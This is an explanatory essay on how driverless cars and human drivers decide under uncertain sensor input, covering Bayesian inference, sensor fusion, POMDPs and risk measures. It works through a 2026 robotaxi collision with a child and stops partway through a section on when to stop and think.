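# How autonomous systems and people decide when their senses are unreliable

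## The problem of acting on doubtful sensor readings

Sensory uncertainty is doubt about the state of the world that comes from noisy, ambiguous, blocked or missing sensor input. Anything that moves among people has to act under it, whether it is a driver in fog, a delivery robot on a crowded pavement or a driverless taxi outside a school. Neuroscience, robotics and the psychology of automation each have their own account of how agents cope. In *Navigating uncertainty*, Cooke, Lingam and colleagues (2026) compare the three and argue that they share one structure, in which the agent infers what is probably out there, then chooses an action by weighing what could go wrong. They also think the accounts are poorly connected, because the mathematics of uncertainty is seldom linked to models of how people behave.

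### A parked van

Take a car driving down a city street towards a parked van. Somebody may be standing behind the van, about to cross.

A human driver sees the near side of the van and the rest of the street, including a school gate, a crossing guard and some other children. She can't see a child behind the van, but she can suspect one is there. *Autonomous Driving is Hard* (Bin Firoz, 2025) gives a similar case, a pedestrian behind a stopped bus, as an example of the missing details that skilled drivers fill in by instinct. The driver can then ease off, leave more room, or carry on at the same speed and trust her brakes.

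An automated car approaches the same van with cameras, radar (which measures distance with radio waves) and lidar (which measures it with laser light). These sensors detect nothing behind the van, so the car's behaviour depends on how its software interprets the missing data. The simplest kind of planner checks its path only against detected objects, so it ignores the possibility of a hidden pedestrian. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulates a pedestrian walking out from between two parked cars. A car whose planner ignored hidden space was still at its initial speed when it detected the pedestrian at 5 metres, while a car whose planner allowed for hidden space had already slowed by 65%.

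Instead of slowing for everything, an autonomous vehicle can keep a fallback ready. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), a simulated car approaches the crest of a hill with a stationary vehicle just beyond it. The planner plans for a clear road, but at every step it makes sure the car could still brake fully from the next planning cycle, 0.2 seconds later. The car stopped in time with this fallback, but not when the planner checked only visible obstacles.

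A car can also lose track of road users it has already detected. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) shows a driving model called SparseDrive losing track of a road user as soon as another vehicle fully hides it, then planning a path through the place where that road user is about to be. Papais's own model allows for the possibility that the hidden road user may still be there and leaves extra clearance. These results come from simulation or replayed data, so they don't establish what a commercial robotaxi does when a real van blocks its view.

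On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last car in a queue of five and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The taxi was coming the other way at 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, though a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet back. The taxi braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries.

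### Five sources of doubt

*Noise* is random scatter in a sensor's readings. Cells in the human retina add some as they turn light into nerve signals, and every electronic sensor adds its own. Delay makes the problem worse. Cooke and colleagues put the lag in human visual processing at up to 100 milliseconds, and a car at 17 mph travels about three-quarters of a metre in that time. Taking more readings or adding a second sensor with different errors can help reduce the effect of noise.

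*Ambiguity* is different, because even a clean reading can fit two states of the world. When the image of a street slides across a driver's eye, part of the sliding comes from her own motion and part from other things moving, and she can't tell from the image alone how much comes from each. Intentions can be ambiguous too, as when an oncoming driver at a junction may be about to yield or about to turn. Waiting might help here, though sharper cameras would do little.

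*Occlusion* means that something solid blocks the line of sight. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) explains that the shape of the space hidden by a parked vehicle depends on both that vehicle and the position of the car's sensors. Children are the main worry because a small hidden space can conceal one, and young children may step out without knowing who has right of way. Clues outside the hidden space can still reveal what is in it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports that a Waymo in San Francisco crushed a cat that had been under it for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car, trying to lure the animal out. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong.

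*Sensor failure* covers lenses blocked by snow, radar blocked by mud, and circuits that stop working. The dangerous failures are those that go undetected, where a blocked sensor reports no obstacles and the software treats the road as empty.

In *unfamiliar scenes*, the sensors still work, but the system's interpretation of their readings becomes unreliable. Cooke and colleagues imagine a prediction model trained in Britain, where people drive on the left, and then deployed in the Netherlands, or one trained on orderly American streets and deployed among the scooters of Vietnam. Roadworks or a deer can cause the same problem. Engineers call such input out-of-distribution because it differs from the data on which the system was trained.

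### Belief, two kinds of uncertainty, and calibration

An agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world, given what it has sensed. For the van, a belief might be a 2% chance that somebody is about to step out. The agent updates its belief when it gets new evidence, ideally using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a belief. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world or the sensor, so more training data would not remove it. An example is whether a pedestrian will speed up or slow down. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge, which, according to Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1*, someone could remedy by gathering the missing information. A car faces this kind of uncertainty on a street unlike any in its training data.

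The van example doesn't fit this classification well. No amount of training can reveal what is behind this particular van, so by the definition the doubt is aleatoric. But whether a child is there is already fixed, and driving a few metres further will reveal the answer. This matters in practice because an agent that can get more information by slowing down or shifting sideways has options it would lack if the outcome were still to be decided by chance.

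Fraunhofer also ranks degrees of ignorance. An agent may know that it lacks some piece of knowledge, be unaware of the gap, or have no way of finding out about it. The first agent can slow down, but the other two have no reason to.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. When it is perfect, nine in ten claims held with 90% confidence are true. Neural networks that compute their probabilities in a single pass tend to be overconfident, according to papers from 2017 and 2021 cited by Cooke and colleagues. One remedy, conformal prediction, adds a margin to each forecast wide enough to contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. That guarantee holds on average, so a system could meet it over a year of driving and still miss often on foggy mornings.

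Calibration alone is not enough either. Suppose that one parked van in a hundred hides somebody about to step out. A system that assigns a 1% probability to every van is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it gives the same estimate on an industrial estate at midnight as outside a school at half past eight in the morning. To be useful, its estimates must also be higher where somebody is more likely to step out.

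### Eyes and sensors compared

The usual starting point is *Sensor Fusion* (Schoettle, 2017), a University of Michigan white paper. Its figures describe typical equipment of that year and are now out of date, but the pattern they show is still instructive.

| Schoettle's figures | Range | Horizontal field of view | Finest angle resolved | In darkness | In bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human eyes | about 1,000 m by day, 75 m at night on low beams | about 120° with both eyes, and the head turns | 0.02° | poor | fair |
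| Radar | 250 m | 15° (long range) to 90° (short range) | 0.5° to 5° | good | good |
| Lidar | 200 m | up to 360° | 0.1° | good | fair |
| Cameras | 150 m single, 100 m or less in stereo | 45° to 90° each | varies widely | fair | poor |

By day, eyes reached further and resolved finer detail than any sensor on the car. At night the reverse was true. Fog, rain and snow impaired eyes, cameras and lidar but had little effect on radar, which was also the worst sensor at identifying objects. Autonomous cars therefore combine several kinds of sensor. All-round coverage is now common, though none of the sensors in the table can see through a van. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* says the system in the Santa Monica car, in use since 2020, covers 360 degrees.

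Machines also had the advantage in delay. Schoettle gave a human driver 1.6 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard in good conditions and 2.5 in poor ones, against 0.5 and 0.75 for an automated car. The machine figures were estimates from conversations with people who knew the designs, because published data were lacking. The distance a car needs to stop is

*d = vt + v² / (2μg)*

where *v* is speed, *t* reaction time, *μ* the friction between tyre and road (0.8 when dry) and *g* the acceleration of gravity. At 17 mph on a dry road this comes to about 7.5 metres for the automated car and 16 for the human. That is a large gap, but a human who approaches the van at 9 mph also stops in about 7.5 metres. Eight miles an hour of caution buys back the whole of the machine's quicker reaction. And a driver who half expects a child will usually react faster than one taken by surprise.

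### Quick choices, slow choices and human oversight

A routine decision is a choice made quickly by recognition, habit or a trained response, like lifting off the accelerator beside a parked van. A deliberative decision compares options or reasons about consequences, which takes time. Dual-process theories in psychology build on a similar contrast. Bin Firoz instead sorts driving decisions by timescale: pressing the brake takes milliseconds to seconds, overtaking or merging takes seconds to minutes, and choosing a route takes minutes to hours. Most deliberation has to happen on the longer timescales. A driver has no time to deliberate once a child is in the road, but could have decided several minutes earlier to avoid the school street at drop-off time.

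Timescale also limits what human oversight can do. It comes in four main forms.

- A driver who must take over sits in the car and resumes control when the automation asks or when she notices trouble herself.
- In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or confirmation and the vehicle keeps control of its own motion.
- In remote driving, a distant person steers and brakes directly, and so inherits the car's blind spots along with the delay of the radio link.
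- A supervisor with a veto lets the system propose an action and can block it before it happens.

Schoettle calculated how much the first arrangement limits a car's speed. If the car's longest-range sensor reaches 250 metres and the driver needs 10 seconds' notice, with enough road left afterwards for an emergency stop, the car can go no faster than about 75 km/h on a dry road. With 30 seconds' notice, the limit falls below 35 km/h. When a child steps out between two cars, there is far less than 10 seconds' warning.

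The Santa Monica car had nobody on board. Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, which means that within set areas or conditions the system does all of the driving, including stopping safely when something fails, and no driver has to take over. According to the NTSB, a remote assistance agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. A remote assistant can help with a blocked lane or a confusing set of cones, where the car can wait for an answer, but could not have prevented this impact once the child had appeared.

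### Good decisions and good outcomes

A decision is good if it was sensible given the stakes and what the agent knew or could have found out. The outcome also depends on luck, so a careful driver can do everything right and still hit somebody. If there is a child behind one of a thousand parked vans, a driver who passes them all at full speed will pass 999 without incident and may well conclude that she drives safely.

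The argument over the Santa Monica collision depends on this difference. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted that this was difficult to verify while Waymo had not released its video. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), called for the company to share it.

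Even if Waymo's number is right, a further objection remains. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school run beforehand and avoided the panic stop, or would have taken another street. He pointed out that older drivers have much better safety records than young drivers, despite having slower reflexes. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he also objects to companies calling a crash physically unavoidable without asking how a careful driver would have responded to the surrounding risks.

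Waymo's comparison and Koopman's objection can both be right. Waymo's model appears to start the human driver at the car's own approach speed and compare what happens next, so it tests reactions. Koopman questions the approach speed itself, which is more relevant to judging the car's decision. Even so, 17 mph wasn't necessarily the wrong speed, because a car that treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child would have to drive very slowly through most of a city. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the document that opened its investigation, NHTSA frames the issue much as Koopman does, asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby.

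The same gap between decision and outcome affects every kind of evidence on this subject. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the odds, so she can score the choice itself, whatever happens on a given trial. Crash records contain only outcomes, and serious crashes are so rare that luck averages out only over a great many miles. Accident investigations can reconstruct a decision in fine detail, but they take place because it ended badly, and everyone who reads them already knows, for example, that there was a child behind the car.

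## The theory of inferring a state and choosing an action

To judge a decision apart from its outcome, we need a standard for what the agent should have done with the information it had. The usual standard comes from probability theory and has two stages. The agent first forms a belief about the state of the world from its sensor readings and what it already knew. It then works out what each action might lead to, scores how bad each outcome would be, and ranks the actions with a risk measure, a rule that turns an action's distribution of possible scores into one number.

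### One structure in three fields

Cooke and colleagues see a shared structure in their three fields, inferring a state and then choosing an action, which they call "inference, then risk". In neuroscience, the theory of optimal feedback control holds that the brain estimates the body's state from the senses and its own motor commands, then chooses movements that keep expected effort and error low. In robotics, a prediction model estimates what other road users may do and a planner picks a path. In the study of behaviour, an example is a pedestrian at a crossing who guesses whether an approaching car will stop, and waits because a wrong guess could lead to serious injury.

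The two-stage account fits robotics best because engineers deliberately build both stages into their systems. For the brain, the evidence comes mostly from simple tasks, and Cooke and colleagues concede that mechanistic models of the brain are far from handling the problems robots face. For behaviour, the account is closer to an analogy, since the paper's own model of "psychological uncertainty", a person's sense of being unable to predict a machine, is a flow chart with no probabilities or costs. The account is therefore safer as a standard for measuring decisions than as a description of how people make them.

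The pedestrian and the car each use the other's behaviour as evidence, which separate accounts of them miss. If she hesitates because she is unsure whether the car will stop, the car's prediction of her next move becomes less certain too. A car that slows early and obviously can reduce the uncertainty on both sides.

### Bayes' rule with two sensors

Suppose a car approaches a spot where, on one approach in a hundred, a person is in the lane. Its camera raises an alarm for 90% of the people who are there, and also on 5% of the occasions when nobody is. The alarm goes off. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

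*P(person | alarm) = P(alarm | person) × P(person) / P(alarm)*

The numerator is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator is the total probability of an alarm, true or false, which is 0.009 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585. The result is 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15.4%.

When the camera raises an alarm, the probability that a person is present is about 15%, much lower than its 90% hit rate might suggest. In 10,000 approaches, the camera detects 90 of the 100 people present but also raises 495 false alarms on the 9,900 occasions when the lane is empty. That makes 5.5 false alarms for every true one, mostly because people are rarely in the lane.

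The car also has a radar, which detects 80% of people and gives false alarms 10% of the time. Here, the radar gives no alarm. The calculation is easier in odds, which start at 1 to 99. A camera alarm is 18 times as likely with a person there as without (0.90 / 0.05), while the lack of a radar alarm is two-ninths as likely (0.20 / 0.90). Multiplying the starting odds by both gives 4 to 99, a probability of 3.9%.

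The car must now choose whether to brake. Suppose a collision has a loss of 1,000, while braking has a loss of 5 for delay and inconvenience but always prevents the collision. The expected loss from driving on is 1,000 times the probability that somebody is there, so braking is better when that probability exceeds 0.5%. At 3.9%, the car should brake, even though the lane will be empty about 25 times in 26.

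The starting probability of 1% is already above the threshold, so without sensor readings the car should brake every time. The sensors are useful because they let it drive on when they detect nothing. The comparison of possible rules below covers 10,000 approaches, and the total includes the cost of necessary stops.

| Rule | Needless stops | Collisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |
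| Always brake | 9,900 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Brake if the camera raises an alarm | 495 | 10 | 12,925 |
| Brake only if both sensors do | about 50 | 28 | about 28,600 |
| Brake if either does | about 1,436 | 2 | about 9,700 |

Braking on either alarm gives the lowest loss, though the car makes nearly 15 needless stops for each necessary one. That result depends heavily on the loss assigned to a stop. If it were 50 instead of 5, the rule with the lowest loss would be to brake only when both sensors raise an alarm, and the car would hit 28 people instead of 2. People who argue about whether a car is too cautious may therefore be disagreeing about how bad a stop is, rather than about the car's sensors.

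### When sensors fail together

When we multiplied the two sensors' evidence, we assumed that their errors are independent: once we know whether a person is there, an error by the camera doesn't change the probability that the radar is also wrong. But real sensors often share causes of error. For example, a roadside object with an awkward shape might make both falsely detect a person.

Suppose the radar still gives false alarms 10% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the camera gives one. The radar's silence after a camera alarm is then weaker evidence that no one is there, so the probability of a person is 8.3% instead of 3.9%. Alarms from both sensors are also weaker evidence of a person, and the probability is only 20%, compared with 59% if the false alarms were independent.

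Misses are more dangerous when the sensors share them. With independent errors, 2 people in 100 go undetected by both sensors. If the radar misses everyone the camera misses, the figure rises to 10, the same as for the camera alone. The radar then adds needless stops without preventing any collisions. A backup that fails in the same fog as the main sensor is therefore a poor one, even if it works well in clear weather. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) makes the more general point that diversifying has no benefit when two costs always rise and fall together.

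### Combining measurements

Many sensor readings are quantities rather than alarms. A camera might put a pedestrian 20 metres away with a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 2 metres, while lidar puts her 24 metres away with a standard deviation of 1 metre. A plain average of 22 metres would not account for the lidar's greater accuracy.

The better method weights each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation. The camera's precision is 0.25 and the lidar's is 1, so the combined estimate is

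*(0.25 × 20 + 1 × 24) / (0.25 + 1) = 23.2 metres*

The precisions add up to 1.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.89 metres. Adding even a poor sensor makes the estimate slightly more precise than using the good one alone. People combine their senses in a similar way, according to several experiments that Cooke and colleagues cite.

This too depends on the errors being independent. If the two sensors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for the camera in this example is zero, and the standard deviation stays at 1 metre. Software that kept the old weights would report a standard deviation of 0.89 metres when the true value was 1.06, which is worse than the lidar alone.

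Fusion also assumes that both sensors are measuring the same thing. In *Seeing Beyond Sight*, Chan (2026) describes this as the causal inference problem, in which the brain has to determine whether two signals came from a common source before combining them. A gap of 4 metres is unremarkable given the errors above, but suppose the camera reports 20 metres and the lidar 34. It is more likely that the camera has found a pedestrian and the lidar a parked car behind her, but the formula still gives a single distance of 31.2 metres, where there may be nothing.

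### Keeping a belief up to date

A moving car gets new readings many times a second, and each belief can serve as the starting point for the next. Engineers call this filtering. In each cycle, the filter predicts how the world has changed, then corrects that prediction using the latest reading.

If the car drives 5 metres closer to the pedestrian at 23.2 metres, the predicted distance is 18.2 metres. She may have moved as well, so the prediction is less certain than the old estimate. If her possible movement has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the standard deviation of the distance rises from 0.89 to 1.34 metres. A new lidar reading then gives 17.4 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Weighting the prediction and the reading by precision, as before, gives an estimate of 17.7 metres with a standard deviation of 0.80 metres. If a van then blocks the view and no reading arrives, the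 filter can keep predicting, with growing uncertainty. The driving model in Papais's work that lost track of road users as soon as they were hidden lacked this ability.

The same procedure can correct for delay. If a reading is a tenth of a second old, the agent can run its prediction forward by that much. Most computational models of human movement assume that the brain does something similar.

This example tracks a mean and a standard deviation, as the widely used Kalman filter does. That works when the uncertainty is about a quantity such as distance, but it works badly when there are several distinct possibilities. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single bell curve would be centred between the two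 floors, where the robot almost certainly isn't. The same problem is common in traffic. An oncoming driver will either turn across the car's path or wait, and the average of those two paths is one she will not take.

The general filter keeps a separate probability for every state:

*b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)*

Here *b(s)* is the old belief in state *s*, *a* is the action taken and *o* is the observation that followed. *T* is the probability that the action leads from *s* to the new state *s′*, and the sum runs over every possible old state *s*. *O* is the probability of the observation in the new state. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

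Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with four squares in a row, where a robot can recognise only the third, its goal. It initially assigns a probability of one-third to each of the other squares. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and goes west otherwise, but stays where it is if a wall at either end blocks it. After one move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four are 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second such move, they are 10%, 16% and 74%. The robot has become fairly sure that it is in square four, because not seeing the goal is also evidence of where it is. Likewise, if several seconds pass at the van and nobody emerges, the probability that somebody was about to step out should fall.

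### Acting to find out more

Filtering infers the state. To choose an action as well, researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible observations, the probabilities *T* and *O* above, and a reward for taking each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent never sees the state directly, so its policy has to choose actions from its belief. Researchers still use this definition, and *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) also starts from the idea that a belief can summarise everything useful in the agent's history.

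The framework does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Every action can do both. Slowing down beside a van, for example, does both and delays the car by a second or two. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

Their best-known illustration is the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them. Opening the safe door brings a reward of 10, and opening the other brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With only one action left, it should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure which is safe. With many actions left, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 97%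 sure. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. An agent with a less reliable sensor should therefore gather more observations before acting, which fits the intuition that a driver should take longer at a junction in fog.

A similar calculation gives the value of a second look in the van example. After the camera raises an alarm and the radar detects nothing, the probability that a person is there is 3.9%, and the best immediate action is to brake, with a loss of 5. Suppose the car can instead slow down and look from a better angle, with a loss of 1, and that this view reveals 99% of people and gives false alarms 2% of the time. The car then brakes if it gets an alarm and drives on otherwise. The expected loss is about 1.7, including the loss from looking and the small chance of missing a person, so looking first reduces the expected loss by about 3.3.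 The look would have no value if no possible reading could change what the car does next.

Delaying a decision can also help an agent whose belief is wrong. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) describes a toy car that wants to turn across the path of an oncoming car. It can turn safely if the other car is fast but must go straight on if the other car is slow, and it tells fast cars from slow ones by colour. From a distance its sensor swaps the colours, so it gets the other car's speed wrong at first. It can move forward one square before deciding, and there it sees the colour correctly and makes the right choice. In this framework a belief is a set of situations the car considers possible, without probabilities, and the plan has to work whatever the surroundings do.

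*Information-seeking decision strategies mitigate risk in dynamic, uncertain environments* (2026) compares two strategies in a changing foraging task. Seeking reward directly earned slightly more on average, while seeking information gave more consistent results. A forager with a long life ahead might prefer the higher average, but the designers of a car that can kill somebody have good reason to accept a slightly lower average in exchange for consistency.

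### Why exact solutions are out of reach

A POMDP defines the best policy precisely, but computing that policy is hard because the number of possible plans grows so quickly with the number of steps. The tiger problem has only three actions and two observations. A four-step plan specifies an action for the start and for every sequence of observations that might follow, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices. With three actions available for each choice, there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. Adding a fifth step raises the number to about 618 trillion.

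A good algorithm discards most of these without examining them, but their number grows so fast that even the remainder soon becomes unmanageable. As *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* explains, earlier observations still matter when the state is hidden, and the number of possible histories also grows exponentially. Beliefs summarize these histories more compactly, but even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. In 1998, Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact method impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Algorithms and computers have improved greatly since, but a street scene has vastly more than 15 states. For a car entering Tokyo's Shibuya crossing, Cooke and colleagues suggest that an optimal solution might take hours to compute, too late to be useful.

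Practical systems therefore use approximations. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (2018) names two common approaches: planning online from the current belief and computing a policy in advance for a sample of beliefs. A shortcut that takes less computation is to plan as though the true state will become visible after the next action. This removes any reason to act to gather information, since the plan assumes that the information will soon be available anyway. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) argues that solvers based on fully observed problems are unsuitable for gathering information in this sort of task. A car using such a shortcut might have an excellent estimate of what could be behind the van and still assign no value to edging out to look.

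### Turning a spread of costs into one number

Every choice so far has been based on expected cost, the average cost over all outcomes, weighted by probability. Majumdar and Pavone question whether a passenger would be reassured to hear that a car doesn't crash on average. The opposite extreme is to rank actions by their worst possible outcome, but they point out that a car that had to rule out every possible crash would never leave the garage.

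Two other measures lie between these. A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome, for example to a 1% chance of collision, and allows any action within that limit. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

If the car's collision risk is exactly 0.5%, half of the worst 1% of outcomes from driving on are collisions, so the average loss in that 1% is 500.

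| Risk measure | Driving on | Braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 5 | 5 | a tie |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 5 | brake |
| Chance constraint (at most 1% risk of collision) | 0.5% | 0% | both allowed |
| CVaR (worst 1%) | 500 | 5 | brake |

The same belief and the same costs can therefore justify different actions. A chance constraint suits yes-or-no events, but it ignores severity, so a bump at 5 mph counts the same as an impact at 40. Majumdar and Pavone show how this can lead to a bad choice with a closely related measure, value at risk, which is the lowest cost that the outcome will exceed no more than a set share of the time. In their example, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. If that share is 30%, value at risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so an agent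 that minimizes it picks the plan with a 20% chance of costing ten billion.

Adding a penalty for variability, as many robotics researchers do, can also fail. Majumdar and Pavone compare a plan whose equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with one whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first plan is never worse and sometimes better, but its costs vary more. The mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first plan and 3.44 for the second, so an agent that minimizes this sum chooses the worse plan.

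Majumdar and Pavone propose six conditions that any sensible measure of risk should meet. Expected cost, worst case and conditional value at risk (CVaR) meet all six. In 2014 the international committee that sets banking rules replaced value at risk with CVaR for similar reasons. Robots face a further difficulty because they make decisions in sequence. Applying CVaR to the total cost of a journey can make a plan look unacceptable at the start even though it would look acceptable from every position the robot could reach one step later. Majumdar and Pavone propose applying the measure afresh at each step, though they admit that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

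CVaR can also be far too cautious. Using the worst 1% here has the same effect as weighting a collision 100 times as heavily, so the car should brake whenever the risk exceeds 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The risk is still 0.024% when the camera and the radar are both silent, so the car would stop at every van, whatever its sensors showed. Using the worst 10% instead would let it drive on when both are silent. Cooke and colleagues describe a car that is safe in traffic but never reaches the airport, because it requires a large gap from other vehicles and so skips every motorway exit.

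None of these measures determines whose costs should count. Majumdar and Pavone express every cost in money, as the deposit that an imaginary Robot Certification Agency would demand before letting a robot out. But the plan that is safest for a car's passengers may put more risk on pedestrians and cyclists, as Cooke and colleagues note. Somebody has to choose how to weigh those risks against each other, and that choice affects how the car behaves.

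### When the model is wrong

These calculations are only as reliable as the model they use. Kaelbling and colleagues begin from "a complete and correct model" of how the world works, which nobody has for a city street. The 1% starting probability in the van example was an assumption. If the true figure is 0.1%, the same two readings give 0.4% instead of 3.9%, and the car should drive on instead of braking. Nothing in the calculation shows which figure is right. Worse, if the model gives a state a probability of zero or leaves it out, no evidence can raise that probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the starting probability.

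Satisficing is the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. *Heuristic Satisficing Inferential Decision Making in Human and Robot Active Perception* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the main argument for satisficing as it applies to robots. Optimising works well in a "small world", where the agent knows the options and their probabilities and has time to calculate. In a "large world", data may be missing or time may run out. An optimiser may then return no solution, and failing to act can be disastrous. Simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, still produce an answer.

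Heuristics can also be more accurate, an idea most associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer. Chen and colleagues call this the less-can-be-more effect and report that rules using only some of a target's features classified it better than methods using all of them. The distance example earlier shows one way this can happen. With correlated errors, "trust the lidar and ignore the camera" had an error of 1 metre, while the supposedly optimal combination had an error of 1.06 metres because it relied on a false assumption. Simple rules also need less computation. By Chen and colleagues' figures, the search over features falls from the order of 2ⁿ steps to the order of *n* log *n* + *n*, which for 20 features means roughly a hundred steps instead of a million. In their search task, heuristics worked in fog where existing planners failed, though an optimiser beat people when the only difficulty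 was that information was expensive.

A Bayesian can reply that heuristics rest on models too, but unstated ones. A rule such as "pass parked vehicles outside a school at no more than 10 mph" makes sense only given some view of how often children step out and how much delay matters. If either changes, the rule doesn't show how to adjust the speed, whereas people can inspect and correct a stated model. In the distance example, the remedy might equally be to measure the correlation and include it in the formula.

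A Bayesian can also allow for doubt about the model by considering a range of sets of probabilities instead of one, and choosing the action with the lowest expected cost under the worst set in that range. Majumdar and Pavone show that every risk measure meeting their conditions is equivalent to a procedure of this kind. For CVaR at 1%, the range includes any set of probabilities in which no outcome is more than 100 times as likely as first estimated. A collision risk of 0.5% could then be as high as 50%, which gives the expected cost of 500 in the table. The apparently extreme dislike of bad outcomes can therefore also be interpreted as distrust of the estimated probabilities. Whether it is reasonable to allow for a hundredfold error depends on how well those estimates have been checked.

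That works well when the probabilities are wrong, but it doesn't help when a possibility is missing from the model, since 100 times zero is still zero. If a car's model had no state for an animal underneath the car, no choice of risk measure would keep the car from pulling away. A simple rule against moving off while somebody is crouching beside the car would prevent this, but only if an engineer had thought to include it.

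## The theory of when to stop and think

A car keeps moving while its driver or software works out the best action. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it travels 15 metres during one second of thought, slightly more than the distance of about 14 metres it needs to brake to a halt on a dry road. An agent therefore has to decide whether to act on its first response or keep thinking, and that decision has its own benefits and drawbacks.

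### How many glances are enough

A driver wants to know whether an oncoming car will turn across her path. She starts at even odds, and each glance doubles the odds of whichever answer it favours, so a single glance is right two times in three. To be 95% confident, she needs odds of 19 to 1. Four glances favouring the same answer bring her to 16 to 1, or 94.1%, and a fifth brings her to 32 to 1, or 97%. Each glance that favours the other answer cancels one of these, so she needs a lead of five, which takes about 14 glances on average.

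| Lead required | Chance of being right | Average number of glances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 89% | 7 |
| 4 | 94% | 10.6 |
| 5 | 97% | 14.1 |

Suppose a driver travelling at 15 metres per second takes three glances a second. If she waits until five more glances favour one answer than the other, she uses 70 metres of road on average. A lead of two uses only 18 metres, but she will be wrong one time in five. Researchers call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. In the tiger problem, the agent's best policy is also to listen until one side has a large enough lead.

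Psychologists and neuroscientists mostly use a continuous version called the drift diffusion model. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* applies it to judgements about which of two directions something is moving in. At each moment the brain receives a piece of evidence, drawn at random from a bell curve with mean *μ = kC*, where *C* is the strength of the motion and *k* is a scaling constant. The evidence adds up until the total reaches an upper bound, *+B*, or a lower bound, *−B*. Which bound it reaches first determines the answer, and when it gets there determines how long the decision takes. Stronger motion makes decisions faster and more accurate, while a higher bound makes them slower and more accurate.

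This model is a special case of the sequential probability ratio test, which *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs* describes as statistically optimal. For a given error rate, no other procedure needs fewer observations on average. People seem able to move the bound. According to *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*, they respond differently when told to favour speed or accuracy, so they have at least some conscious control over the trade-off.

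The 95% target makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad. If they are weighted as they were earlier for the parked van, a driver should carry on only when the risk is below 0.5%. Starting from even odds, glances that suggest an empty road must outnumber those that suggest an obstacle by eight before she carries on, whereas braking is justified without any glances. The arithmetic also assumes that the glances are independent. If the same patch of fog misleads her every time, five glances that agree provide no more evidence than one, and her confidence should be 67% instead of 97%.

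### What a second of thought is worth

A glance gives an agent new information, while thinking reworks information it already has. The agent should continue either one if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, turn this into a rule for animals that can act either from habit or by planning. The habit system stores an estimate of each action's value, along with how uncertain that estimate is. Planning works out the consequences afresh, which takes longer. The animal should plan only if

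*VPI(a) > R × τ*

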